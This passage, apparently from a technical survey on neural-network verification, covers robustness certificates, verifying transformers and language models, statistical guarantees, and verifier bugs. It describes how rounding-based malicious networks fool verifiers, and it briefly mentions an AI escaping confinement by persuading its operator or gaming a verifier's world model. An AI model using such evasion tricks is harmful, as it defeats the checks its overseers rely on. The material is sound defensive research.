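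Developers can also retrain on a verifier's counterexamples, as the ACAS Xu team planned to do after property 8 failed. Retraining can correct the network's output on those inputs but not on nearby ones, or break a property that held before. To catch these problems, developers need to recheck every property after each round and see whether new counterexamples keep appearing near the old ones. Retraining on counterexamples also doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds, so the result may just change from "violated" to "unknown".

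### Whether a small ε matters for security

An attacker does not have to keep pixel changes within 2/255, and can instead rotate an image, cover part of it or put a sticker on the object itself. The image may also have been altered before it reached the network, in which case a certificate shows only that small further changes won't alter the answer the attacker chose. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more protection than they have.

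*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) replies that robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. It also argues that certificates end the cycle in which researchers publish defences that others soon break, and that accuracy, robustness and provability may not fundamentally conflict.

The reply about the cycle of attacks and defenses is right for changes within ε, where no future attack can succeed if the verifier is sound. But an attacker can still use changes outside that limit. There may be no fundamental conflict between accuracy and provability, though every method in the tables above still gives up accuracy for proofs. The most convincing reply is that robustness is a minimal requirement, but this concedes most of the criticism, since a system can meet a minimal requirement and still be insecure.

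The criticism is weaker when the danger is error rather than attack. If a network reads an altitude sensor with a known maximum error, a box extending that far on either side of a reading contains every true altitude that could have produced it. A proof over that box covers the actual risk from sensor error, and ε comes from the sensor's data sheet instead of a benchmark.

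## When the network is too large for a full proof

Certified training is an option only for developers who can retrain the network and accept lower accuracy. Anyone who has to verify a large network without retraining it soon runs into limits of memory and precision. When those limits rule out a full proof, it may still be possible to get a statistical guarantee or to prove something about a smaller part of the system.

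### Memory

Size alone does not rule out a proof, as α,β-CROWN's results on the 138-million-parameter VGGNet-16 showed. The 18 properties for this network cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck proved 16 of them, PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each, and the remaining tools proved none.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies GPU memory as the practical limit. Standard tools keep all the weights and linear-bound coefficients on one GPU. VGGNet-16's weights need only about 0.55 GB, but its first two layers have 3.2 million neurons each. Storing a coefficient for every pair of neurons across the two layers would take about 41,000 GB, compared with the 24 GB available on the competition's GPU.

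Tools can still handle VGGNet-16 because each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, so almost all of these coefficients are zero. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead divide the matrices among several processors, using two techniques that developers already use to train large models. This accommodates larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

### Why attention is hard to bound

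Transformers, which include nearly all current language models, cannot use the same shortcut, because their attention layers connect every part of the input to every other part. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. In an attention layer, affine steps turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the query of one multiplied by the key of the other, entry by entry, and added up. A function called softmax then turns one token's scores s1, ..., sn into weights:

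```
wj = e^sj / (e^s1 + ... + e^sn)
```

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer's output for that token is the weighted average of all the values.

The first difficulty is that a query and a key both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product of two unknowns. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual relaxation, which encloses the product xy between two planes. If x lies between lx and ux, and y between ly and uy, then:

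```
x·y ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy
x·y ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly
```

The upper plane exceeds the product by (x − lx)·(uy − y), which is never negative, so the bound is sound. At the midpoint of both ranges, this error is a quarter of the product of their widths. Doubling the width of every range therefore quadruples the error, while the error of a relaxed ReLU doubles. Each attention score in the language model GPT-2 is a sum of 64 such products.

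Softmax adds an exponential and a division. The usual method bounds the exponential above and below with straight lines, does the same for the reciprocal of the denominator, and multiplies the results, which requires the product relaxation again.

Bounding the numerator and denominator of softmax separately can be very imprecise. Suppose two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1. The first token's weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. But a verifier that bounds the two parts separately with intervals gets a range of 0.07 to 3.69, even though no weight can exceed 1.

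*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) avoids this loss by optimising the softmax exactly. Raising one score pulls the average towards that token's value. For fixed values, the average is therefore largest when tokens with high values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting n tokens by value, a verifier needs to compare only about n combinations instead of 2^n.

Even this is exact only if the scores can vary independently. If both scores in the example always rise and fall together, the true weight is 0.5 for every input, but the separate ranges still allow anything from 0.12 to 0.88. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead use abstract interpretation with adjustable parameters in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

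All these errors stay small in the competition's vision transformers, which have two or three layers with three attention heads each and divide a 32-by-32 image into 4 or 16 patches. The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine step once training ends. The two networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. Even with these simplifications, with ε at 1/255 and 100 seconds per property, Vibecheck proved only 111 of the 200 properties and PyRAT only 70, while α,β-CROWN proved 123.

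### Language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts with BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters that predicts whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The property to be verified is that the prediction stays the same when the vectors representing the words change slightly.

The paper then applies its method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters in 12 blocks. The property to verify is that the most likely next token stays the same. GPT-2 computes a score for each of 50,257 possible tokens, and bounding them all through their derivatives would take too long, so the method builds its zonotope for only some of them. It also relies on a constant that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. If the true constant is larger than the value they used,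 a certificate could be false, so the GPT-2 result is weaker than a proof.

Other recent work covers less of the network or accepts more "unknown" answers. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) certifies a single attention head with the dimensions of GPT-2, which has 144 heads. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the tool CORA to pass zonotopes through language models, a sound but incomplete method. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen published ZonoGPT, an abstract domain intended for large GPT models.

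Nobody has proved a behavioural property of a complete frontier language model. Kimi K2, a model released for download in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The input sets in these proofs are also tiny. If the region around a prompt's vectors is too small to reach the vector of any other word, the prompt itself is the only text in it. A useful safety property would have to cover every prompt users might write and the model's entire reply, and most such properties, like "never gives dangerous medical advice", have no formula.

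### Guarantees that involve probability

Statistical methods only have to run the network, so they work on networks of any design. They provide three different kinds of guarantee:

| Method | Guarantee | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | With 99.9% confidence, no change to this input shorter than R alters the smoothed classifier's answer | The noise that the method adds to estimate R |
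| Conformal inference | A new random input gives an output in the computed range with probability at least 99% | The new input and the earlier sample that set the range |
| Failure-rate estimate | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 100,000 random inputs violate the property | The test sample, for the confidence; future inputs, for the failure rate |

The percentages are examples, and users can choose stricter ones if they take more samples.

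Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard form of randomised smoothing in 2019. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed version. This version adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and gives whichever answer the original network returns most often. If that answer has probability p, and p is more than a half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the input whose straight-line length is less than

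```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula comes from the worst case. Noisy inputs lead to the answer A with probability p. Shifting the input by a distance d reduces this probability most if a flat boundary separates the inputs that lead to A from all others, and the shift is straight towards it. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above a half as long as d is less than R.

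For example, if p is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values, a ball of this radius contains a box with an ε of about 3/255. For an input to VGGNet-16, the same ball contains a box with an ε of only 0.4/255, because R limits the total change across all values and the input has many more of them.

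Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from many noisy runs. If all 100,000 runs return A, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 3.8σ. More noise would increase R but also make the images harder to classify. Cohen and co-workers certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that unlucky noise made R too large. If R is correct, the guarantee covers every change within it, including any an attacker chooses. However, it applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the original network many times for every answer. A product that runs the original network once per image has no such guarantee.

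Conformal inference gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose we run the two-input network on 999 random points in the square and sort the outputs. The output for a new random point is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it is at most the 990th value with probability at least 99%. That value would be about 1.96. The true maximum is 2, and about 0.5% of the square violates the property y ≤ 1.98, so a user who treated the conformal range as a proof would wrongly conclude that the property holds.

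NNV's statistical mode uses conformal inference. Tumlin and colleagues apply it to networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray. The computation required depends on how long the network takes to run, not on how many unstable neurons it has, and the resulting ranges are much narrower than those from sound bounds.

Researchers can also estimate a network's failure rate by running it on random inputs. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − q)^n. This is about 5% when q is 3/n, so 300,000 runs without a failure support a rate below 1 in 100,000. Supporting a rate below one in a billion would take three billion such runs. Researchers are now seeking probabilistic bounds for language models too, as in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

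Both of these methods would probably miss the diamond that section one added to the two-input network. It covers one two-millionth of the square, so a 95% chance of hitting it would take about six million random runs. If the application draws its inputs at random from the square, such a rare failure may be acceptable. Neither guarantee applies against an attacker, or if conditions change after the test, because the inputs no longer come from the tested distribution.

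### Proving a small filter instead

A developer can also put a small network in front of a large one and verify the small one. The sentence classifiers in the competition's safeNLP problem set are such filters for chatbots. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. If a filter detects such a question, the chatbot can return a fixed reply written by a person instead of one generated by the language model.

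A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into an embedding, here a vector of 30 numbers. The filter then classifies the embedding with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so it has only about 4,200 parameters. To make a property, the proposers took a sentence that the filter should detect and produced variations with the same meaning. They changed characters and words, and used another language model, Vicuna, to rephrase whole sentences. The precondition is the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variations, and the postcondition is that the filter detects every point in the box.

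α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 properties with a limit of 20 seconds each. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662.

A proof here shows that the filter detects any sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, including sentences nobody thought of. It does not show that the embedding of a new way of asking the question will fall inside the box. Suppose a box is built from 39 variations. A 40th variation produced in the same way would fall within the box's range on any given one of the 30 numbers about 95% of the time. If the numbers varied independently, it would fall within all 30 ranges only about 21% of the time. The numbers are probably not independent, so the true share may be higher. Developers should measure that share on variations they did not use to build the boxes.

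The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which may place an unrelated sentence inside the box. The filter would then be certain to misclassify that sentence. Some of the 662 violations may be harmless because no sentence has the counterexample's embedding. To check, a developer can search for real sentences with embeddings near the counterexample.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers argue that advanced AI needs proofs despite these limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a system with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI's behaviour satisfies the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The co-authors include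 Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, and Max Tegmark.

The proposal is more plausible than the state of language-model verification suggests, because the verifier does not have to analyse the largest network. An AI could propose a plan or design a small controller, and the verifier would check only the plan or controller. The competition's lsnc problems are small-scale examples of this kind of check. They combine a neural controller with a model of a drone, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80.

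In those problems, though, the model of the drone is itself a small network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. The proofs show that this model is stable. They apply to a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the model and the real drone.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody can model the world well enough to prove that a system is safe from the most serious threats. A drone's motion follows a few known equations, but proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a world model that predicts what it does in a human body, and proving that a message is harmless would require one that predicts how people will react. Capable AI makes this problem worse, because a system that searches through millions of plans for one that passes the verifier may find a plan that passes only because the world model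 is wrong.

Supporters can answer that engineers have always worked with imperfect models and added safety margins. A world model could likewise allow for more than can really happen, just as a relaxation contains every real behaviour of a network and some that are impossible. But as with relaxations, if the model allows too much, the verifier can approve almost nothing. The proposal therefore depends on a model that includes everything that could really happen but is precise enough to permit useful actions. That seems achievable for a drone or a power grid, but nobody has shown how to build such a model for an AI that talks to people and acts on the internet.

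In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes a way to avoid most of the modelling. Developers would use their most powerful networks to discover algorithms instead of deploying them. AI would then write each algorithm as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets a specification. Nobody would need to read the code or the proof, because a program of about 300 lines can check the proof.

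AI is quickly getting better at proving code correct. According to Tegmark, its success rate on existing code rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the code and the proof from a specification alone, it succeeded in 27% of cases in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. These figures date from 2025, so current models probably do better.

Tegmark's proposal is the stronger of the two for software, because a programming language already has exact rules that can serve as the world model. It still needs the right specification. For example, if a sorting program is required only to produce output in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. It is also unclear how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into readable code. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, but tasks without a written definition, such as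 recognising pedestrians, may be an exception.

A more modest option is to verify the software that confines an AI system. In 2025, the company BlueRock published its specifications and proofs for the NOVA hypervisor, a program that keeps virtual machines separate on one computer. These proofs don't require a model of the AI inside. They can rule out certain ways for the AI to break out through software, but not the possibility that it persuades its operator to give it access.

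## Checking the verifier's answer

A verifier is a large program, usually without a proof of its own correctness, so it can wrongly answer "holds" even when its method is sound. The answer can also be correct for the file that the verifier read but not for the product. The table lists the four main causes.

| Cause | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the verifier | The tool handles one type of layer incorrectly | It answers "holds" on a problem with a known counterexample |
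| Rounding inside the verifier | A computed upper bound falls just below the true maximum | Answers close to the threshold change when the tool uses more precise arithmetic |
| Different arithmetic in the product | The product's chip adds the same numbers in a different order | Outputs differ slightly from those of the verified file, and a few inputs near a boundary get a different answer |
| Faulty model conversion | The exported file treats the edges of an image differently from the original model | Outputs differ clearly, even on ordinary inputs |

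### How rounding changes an answer

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while networks usually run on 32-bit numbers with 24 significant binary digits. This format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2^24), but above that it skips every second one. Let C be 16,777,216, and consider this network:

```
y = ReLU(C + x1 + x2) − C
```

Suppose x1 and x2 both lie between 0.9 and 1. In real arithmetic, y is x1 + x2, which is at least 1.8, so the property y ≥ 1.5 holds. Now suppose a 32-bit program adds the numbers from left to right at the input (1, 1). C + 1 lies halfway between two numbers that the format can store, and it rounds to C. Adding x2 gives C again, so y is 0. The same happens for every other input in the range, so the property always fails. If the program instead adds x1 and x2 first, it gets C + 2 at (1, 1), which the format can store, so y is 2. With this order,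 the property holds for every input in the range.

Few trained networks would contain such a large constant, and rounding errors are normally much smaller. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic example with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic, SoftSign always increases with x. At x = 15, the 32-bit result is exactly 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but it rounds up to 16.00000381, and the result drops to 0.93749994. A proof in real arithmetic that SoftSign is monotonic therefore does not hold for the program.

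An error in the seventh decimal place can change a verdict only if the property holds by a margin that small. But complete verifiers can prove properties with very small margins, and an attacker can search for inputs where the margin is this small.

### Misleading a verifier on purpose

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) carried out such a search on two ordinary image classifiers, one for digits and one for small colour photographs. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the optimiser Gurobi. They took an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the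 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network misclassified the image.

The software library PyTorch can compute a convolutional layer in several ways, and Jia and Rinard tried five of them on 32 images per network. In 82 of 320 attempts, they found an image within ε that the network misclassifies, although the verifier had proved that none exists. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes, and matrix multiplication on a graphics processor for only 8. So whether a proof holds can depend on how the network is implemented.

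CROWN's looser bounds gave it some protection. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, which were too close to the limit for its bounds to prove anything. This protection is accidental, and Jia and Rinard built a network that defeated it. The network contains a neuron whose input never becomes positive in real arithmetic but comes as close to zero as possible, and it compares this neuron's output with a constant score of 0.0000001. CROWN proved that the neuron always outputs zero. In all five implementations, rounding errors lifted the output above the constant for some inputs and changed the network's answer.

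In those attacks, the verifier's model of the network differed from what the network computes. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, instead built networks for which rounding errors inside a complete verifier made it compute the wrong robustness. A verifier based on bound propagation can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. DeepZ and DeepPoly, the zonotope and linear-bound methods, do so for networks that compute each neuron as a plain sum of products.

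Careful rounding in the verifier does not help if the product uses different arithmetic. Later work exploited this with malicious classifiers that behave normally on most systems and swap their answers on one. The network with the constant C can be used this way. If x1 and x2 are fixed at 1, an extra neuron ReLU(1 − y) outputs 0 where the system computes y = 2 and 1 where it computes y = 0. An attacker could add a large multiple of this neuron to the score of a wrong class. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would correctly prove that the neuron is always zero, but the network would still fail on any chip that adds from left to right in 32 bits. This is a danger for a company that accepts networks from outsiders based on a proof.

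Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge rounding errors as much as necessary. They recommend specifying, for every sound verifier, which implementations its results cover. Engineers can then check whether a proof applies to their implementation, but changing the chip or even the convolution algorithm may invalidate the proof.

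Another option is to restrict the network to numbers that computers can add exactly, so the order of addition no longer affects the result. Networks with weights of only +1 or −1, like the competition's traffic-sign networks, are an extreme case of this.

### Verifying the C code itself

Software verifiers analyse ordinary programs, including their number formats and rounding. If engineers translate a network into C and write the property as a check at the end of the program, a software verifier could in principle prove that the product's own code satisfies the property. Number formats matter a great deal in safety-critical software, where a conversion error once destroyed a $370 million rocket.

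Manino and colleagues tested this approach with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. In most cases, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. For functions of one 32-bit number, they found it by trying all 4.3 billion inputs. They ran eight software verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for the annual software verification competition, and gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, a tool solved 11% of the programs and gave a wrong answer on 3%.

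| Programs | Number | Solved, on average | Wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small artificial networks | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Control networks from the 2022 neural network competition | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that predict how a physical system evolves | 35 | 0% | 0% |

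The 3% figure is low only because it counts the many cases in which the tools gave no answer. Of the 1,018 definite answers, 225 (22%) were wrong. Nearly all of these were false alarms, but ten were false proofs, all from the tool PeSCo. CBMC solved the most programs (371) but got 121 wrong. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, solved 162 and gave no wrong answers.

Many of the errors involved functions such as the exponential. The C language doesn't specify their exact results, which depend on the mathematical library, so a verifier has to assume a result or give no answer. When the researchers supplied the code for these functions, the wrong answers from CBMC and another tool, Pinaka, almost disappeared. PeSCo and a fourth tool, CPAChecker, gave more answers than before, but most of them were wrong.

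A feedforward network is a simple program, yet tools built for verifying programs can barely handle it, probably because they can't use the simplification that network verifiers depend on. In real arithmetic, a network becomes a single affine function once every ReLU's state is known. With rounding, every addition and multiplication is slightly nonlinear, and a network with 170,000 parameters performs hundreds of thousands of them. Engineers must currently choose between a proof about an idealised version of a large network and a proof about the real code of a very small one. Manino and colleagues plan to bring branch and bound and linear bounds into software verification, which might narrow this gap.

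Progress has been uneven. An earlier version of the benchmark exposed a faulty implementation of an unrelated technique in ESBMC. Fixing it reduced the tool's wrong answers on the current benchmark from 295 to zero in 2024. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114 but got none wrong.

### Errors in converting the model

Developers usually train a network in one program and export it to an ONNX file for the verifier. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the verifier proves something about the exported network, not the original. The ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence, without a mathematical definition, and for several other operators it refers to the documentation of other software. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently while both follow the documentation.

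Manino and colleagues had to convert networks in the other direction, from ONNX to C, and checked whether known counterexamples still worked. For 2 of 208 violated properties, none of the known counterexamples worked on the C version. This check could detect only violations that disappeared, not new ones that the conversion introduced.

Comparing the outputs of the exported file and the product can expose missing rescaling. If the engineer also includes the original model, the comparison exposes large conversion errors. A difference of about a millionth is probably due to rounding, while a difference of several per cent probably means that a layer or setting has changed. The comparison should include inputs at the limits of the allowed ranges, where a difference in how the programs treat unusual values is most likely to appear.

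### Tests with known answers

If one verifier returns "holds" and nobody can find a counterexample, there is usually no way to tell whether the answer is right. In 2023, Marabou returned "holds" for every property in a competition set of vision transformers. No other tool could refute any of these results, but they later turned out to be unsound. Researchers have since built test problems whose answers they know in advance.

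Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, hid counterexamples inside small networks. For each property, they picked a random point near the edge of the box of allowed inputs and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. These aims conflict, because correcting the network's answer at one attacked point tends to make it wrong at another. They therefore trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together, not just the latest ones.

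They then attacked every network much harder than a verifier normally would, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded any counterexample that an attack could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Each one shows that a property is false, so a verifier that returns "holds" for that property has a bug. In the two networks they examined, changing each input value of a counterexample by less than 0.001 was typically enough to produce a correctly classified input, which helps explain why the attacks missed these counterexamples.

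The test found errors in three of the four verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different amount. On one network, α,β-CROWN falsely proved all nine properties when it split ReLUs and six of the nine when it split inputs. The developers have fixed the library.

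This bug also shows why agreement between two tools is not enough reason to accept an answer, since tools that share a library can share its mistakes. A useful check has to come from a tool with separate code for computing bounds, such as PyRAT, which made no errors in the test.

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported proving 19 of 20 properties of vision transformers and all ten properties of a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspected a problem in its connection to Gurobi but did not find the cause. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team supplied a set of properties that are all false. Kaulen and colleagues note that a verifier that answers "holds" for any of them probably has a bug.

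The answers to SAT ReLU problems are known from logic instead of training. Each problem encodes a formula made of clauses, much like the proof that verification is NP-complete, and a counterexample exists only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the whole formula. Manino and colleagues created satisfiable formulas by choosing the values first and adding only clauses that agree with them. They created unsatisfiable formulas by starting with a contradiction, "A" and "not A", and repeatedly replacing a clause with two longer ones. For example, "A" becomes "A or B" and "A or not B". Whatever B is, the two clauses together still require A, so the contradiction remains but is harder to see.

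The original NP-completeness proof failed at the step that forces each input to be 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues enforce this with the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which, for x between 0 and 1, holds only at 0 and 1. PeSCo's ten false proofs were all on C versions of their networks.

SoundnessBench cannot reveal a verifier that reports violations where there are none. For that, the property has to be true for a reason that does not depend on any verifier. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe several ways to build such problems. One starts with a layer that computes

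```
t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)
```

for each input x. Between a and b, both ReLUs output zero and the result is always t. Any network placed after this layer, however large, therefore gives the same answer for every allowed input. In another construction, pairs of neurons are each unstable, but at least one in every pair is always active. A method that relaxes each neuron separately cannot see this.

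On 225 properties built to be true, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum reported a total of eight false violations, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Many of the errors came from numerical tolerances, especially when ε was at least 99.9% of the largest value at which the network is robust. The researchers computed that largest value with a mixed-integer program. If the program ran with ordinary rounding, a label of "true" so close to the limit is less certain than one proved in a few lines of algebra. They also checked their polynomial networks with a numerical search, which could miss a violation.

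The most serious bug appeared when Troxell and colleagues made ε slightly too large, so that the property was false. One open-source verifier, which the researchers do not name, checked each incorrect class in turn during an early stage but returned only the last result. If a digit classifier could mistake a 7 for a 1 but not for a 9, and the verifier checked 9 last, it returned "holds". Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

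Dijkstra's point about testing applies to verifiers too, so passing all these tests does not show that a verifier has no bugs.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also causes trouble when checking a counterexample by running the network. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the property's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem being solved. On the two-input network from the earlier sections, y ≤ 2 holds for every input in the square. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could submit (1.0001, 0), where y is 2.0002, and claim a violation. One tool could then receive credit for proving the property and another for refuting it.

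Since 2026, the input must satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor and ignore the output the tool reported. If the computed output breaks the postcondition exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" loses points. If the output falls short of breaking the postcondition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers record the counterexample separately and do not use it against other tools.

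This compromise avoids penalizing a tool for tiny differences between its arithmetic and the reference software's, but it can reward a wrong answer. Suppose the property were y ≤ 2.00005, which is true. A tool that submitted (1, 1) as a counterexample, where y is 2, would still receive full points because it misses a violation by only 0.00005. The same tolerance matters more for a network whose scores differ by thousandths than for one whose scores differ by hundreds. The reference software also rounds, so a counterexample extremely close to the threshold could pass on one version and fail on the next. Using one fixed version makes the competition's verdict repeatable, but a developer who receives such a counterexample should run it on the product before deciding what it means.

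### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also justify an answer of "holds" by producing a proof for a smaller, separate program to check. For branch and bound, the proof is the tree of cases, with a short calculation at each leaf showing that the case contains no counterexample.

The two-input network with the property y ≤ 2.5 had three leaves. In each one, the verifier assumes a violation, y ≥ 2.5, and combines it with other constraints until the variables disappear:

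| Case | Constraints to combine with y ≥ 2.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y = h2; h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1; half of x1 ≤ 1; half of −x2 ≤ 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1; twice x1 ≤ 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

The proof has to store only the multipliers, such as the "twice" in the last row. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the result is impossible. It also confirms that each split covers both signs of z, and that every relaxed constraint, such as the upper line for h2 in the first row, follows from valid bounds.

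The checker does not rely on how the verifier found the multipliers, so a bug in the search cannot make the checker accept a false proof. Small rounding errors in the multipliers are usually harmless. Suppose the verifier had stored 0.999 instead of 1 as the multiplier for y = 2·x1 in the last case. The checker would get 2.5 ≤ 0.001·y + 1.998·x1. Since y is at most 4 and x1 at most 1, the right side is at most 2.002, and the contradiction remains. If the error were large enough to remove the contradiction, the checker would reject the proof.

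The main disadvantage of these proofs is their size. The size of a Marabou proof depends mainly on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*). Producing proofs also takes a lot of memory and requires turning off some features that make the verifier fast.

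The 2017 run on property 6 of the ACAS Xu networks needed about 550,000 splits, and each network has 305 neurons, counting the outputs. If every leaf stored one 8-byte multiplier per neuron, the proof would take up about 1.3 GB, not counting any intermediate bounds. Checking a leaf would take about as many multiplications as running the network once, roughly one for each of its 13,000 or so weights, so the whole check would need around seven billion. Finding the proof took 50 hours, but an ordinary computer could check it in seconds or minutes, though exact fractions would take longer.

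Elboher and colleagues propose making proofs smaller by simplifying the network. The tool CORA merges neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer to cover the resulting error. Marabou then proves the property for the smaller network, and a second proof shows that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original. To save time, the method produces a proof only after an ordinary run has succeeded. The paper gives the design and the proof rules but no measurements, so the space savings are still unknown.

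Few tools can produce proofs. Marabou can, but Zhou and colleagues note that this does not help check most other verifiers, which were built independently. A tool such as α,β-CROWN could in principle export the multipliers from its linear bounds, but it can examine more than a billion cases in one run, and storing a certificate for each would be a problem.

The checker can also have bugs, but it is much smaller than a verifier, so researchers can prove it correct. Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker uses exact arithmetic, and they verified it with the theorem prover. Its users no longer have to trust Marabou or Gurobi, only Imandra and the statement of what the checker should do.

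That statement is still about the network file and real arithmetic. For the network with the constant C, the checker would correctly accept a proof that y ≥ 1.5, but a 32-bit program that adds from left to right would output 0.

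## From a verified network to a safe system

A proof about a network covers only the network's outputs, even when a second program has checked the proof. A machine's safety also depends on the sensors that supply the inputs, the code that rescales them, the motors or brakes that carry out the commands, and the physics of the machine. The machine can still crash because a sensor was off by a metre, even if the network satisfies its property on every input.

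### From metres to vectors and back

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the earlier example of a car in a crosswind to show what a complete safety proof involves. The car must stay within 3 metres of the centre of the road, as long as the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives two sensor readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but not the wind speed or the true position.

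Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between quantities in the world and the vectors a network works with the embedding gap. They divide the proof into three steps:

1. **System:** any controller c with |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, for current and previous readings x and y within 3.25 metres of the centre, keeps the car on the road.
2. **Translation:** any network that satisfies the scaled version of this property becomes such a controller once its inputs and outputs are converted.
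3. **Network:** the trained network satisfies the scaled version.

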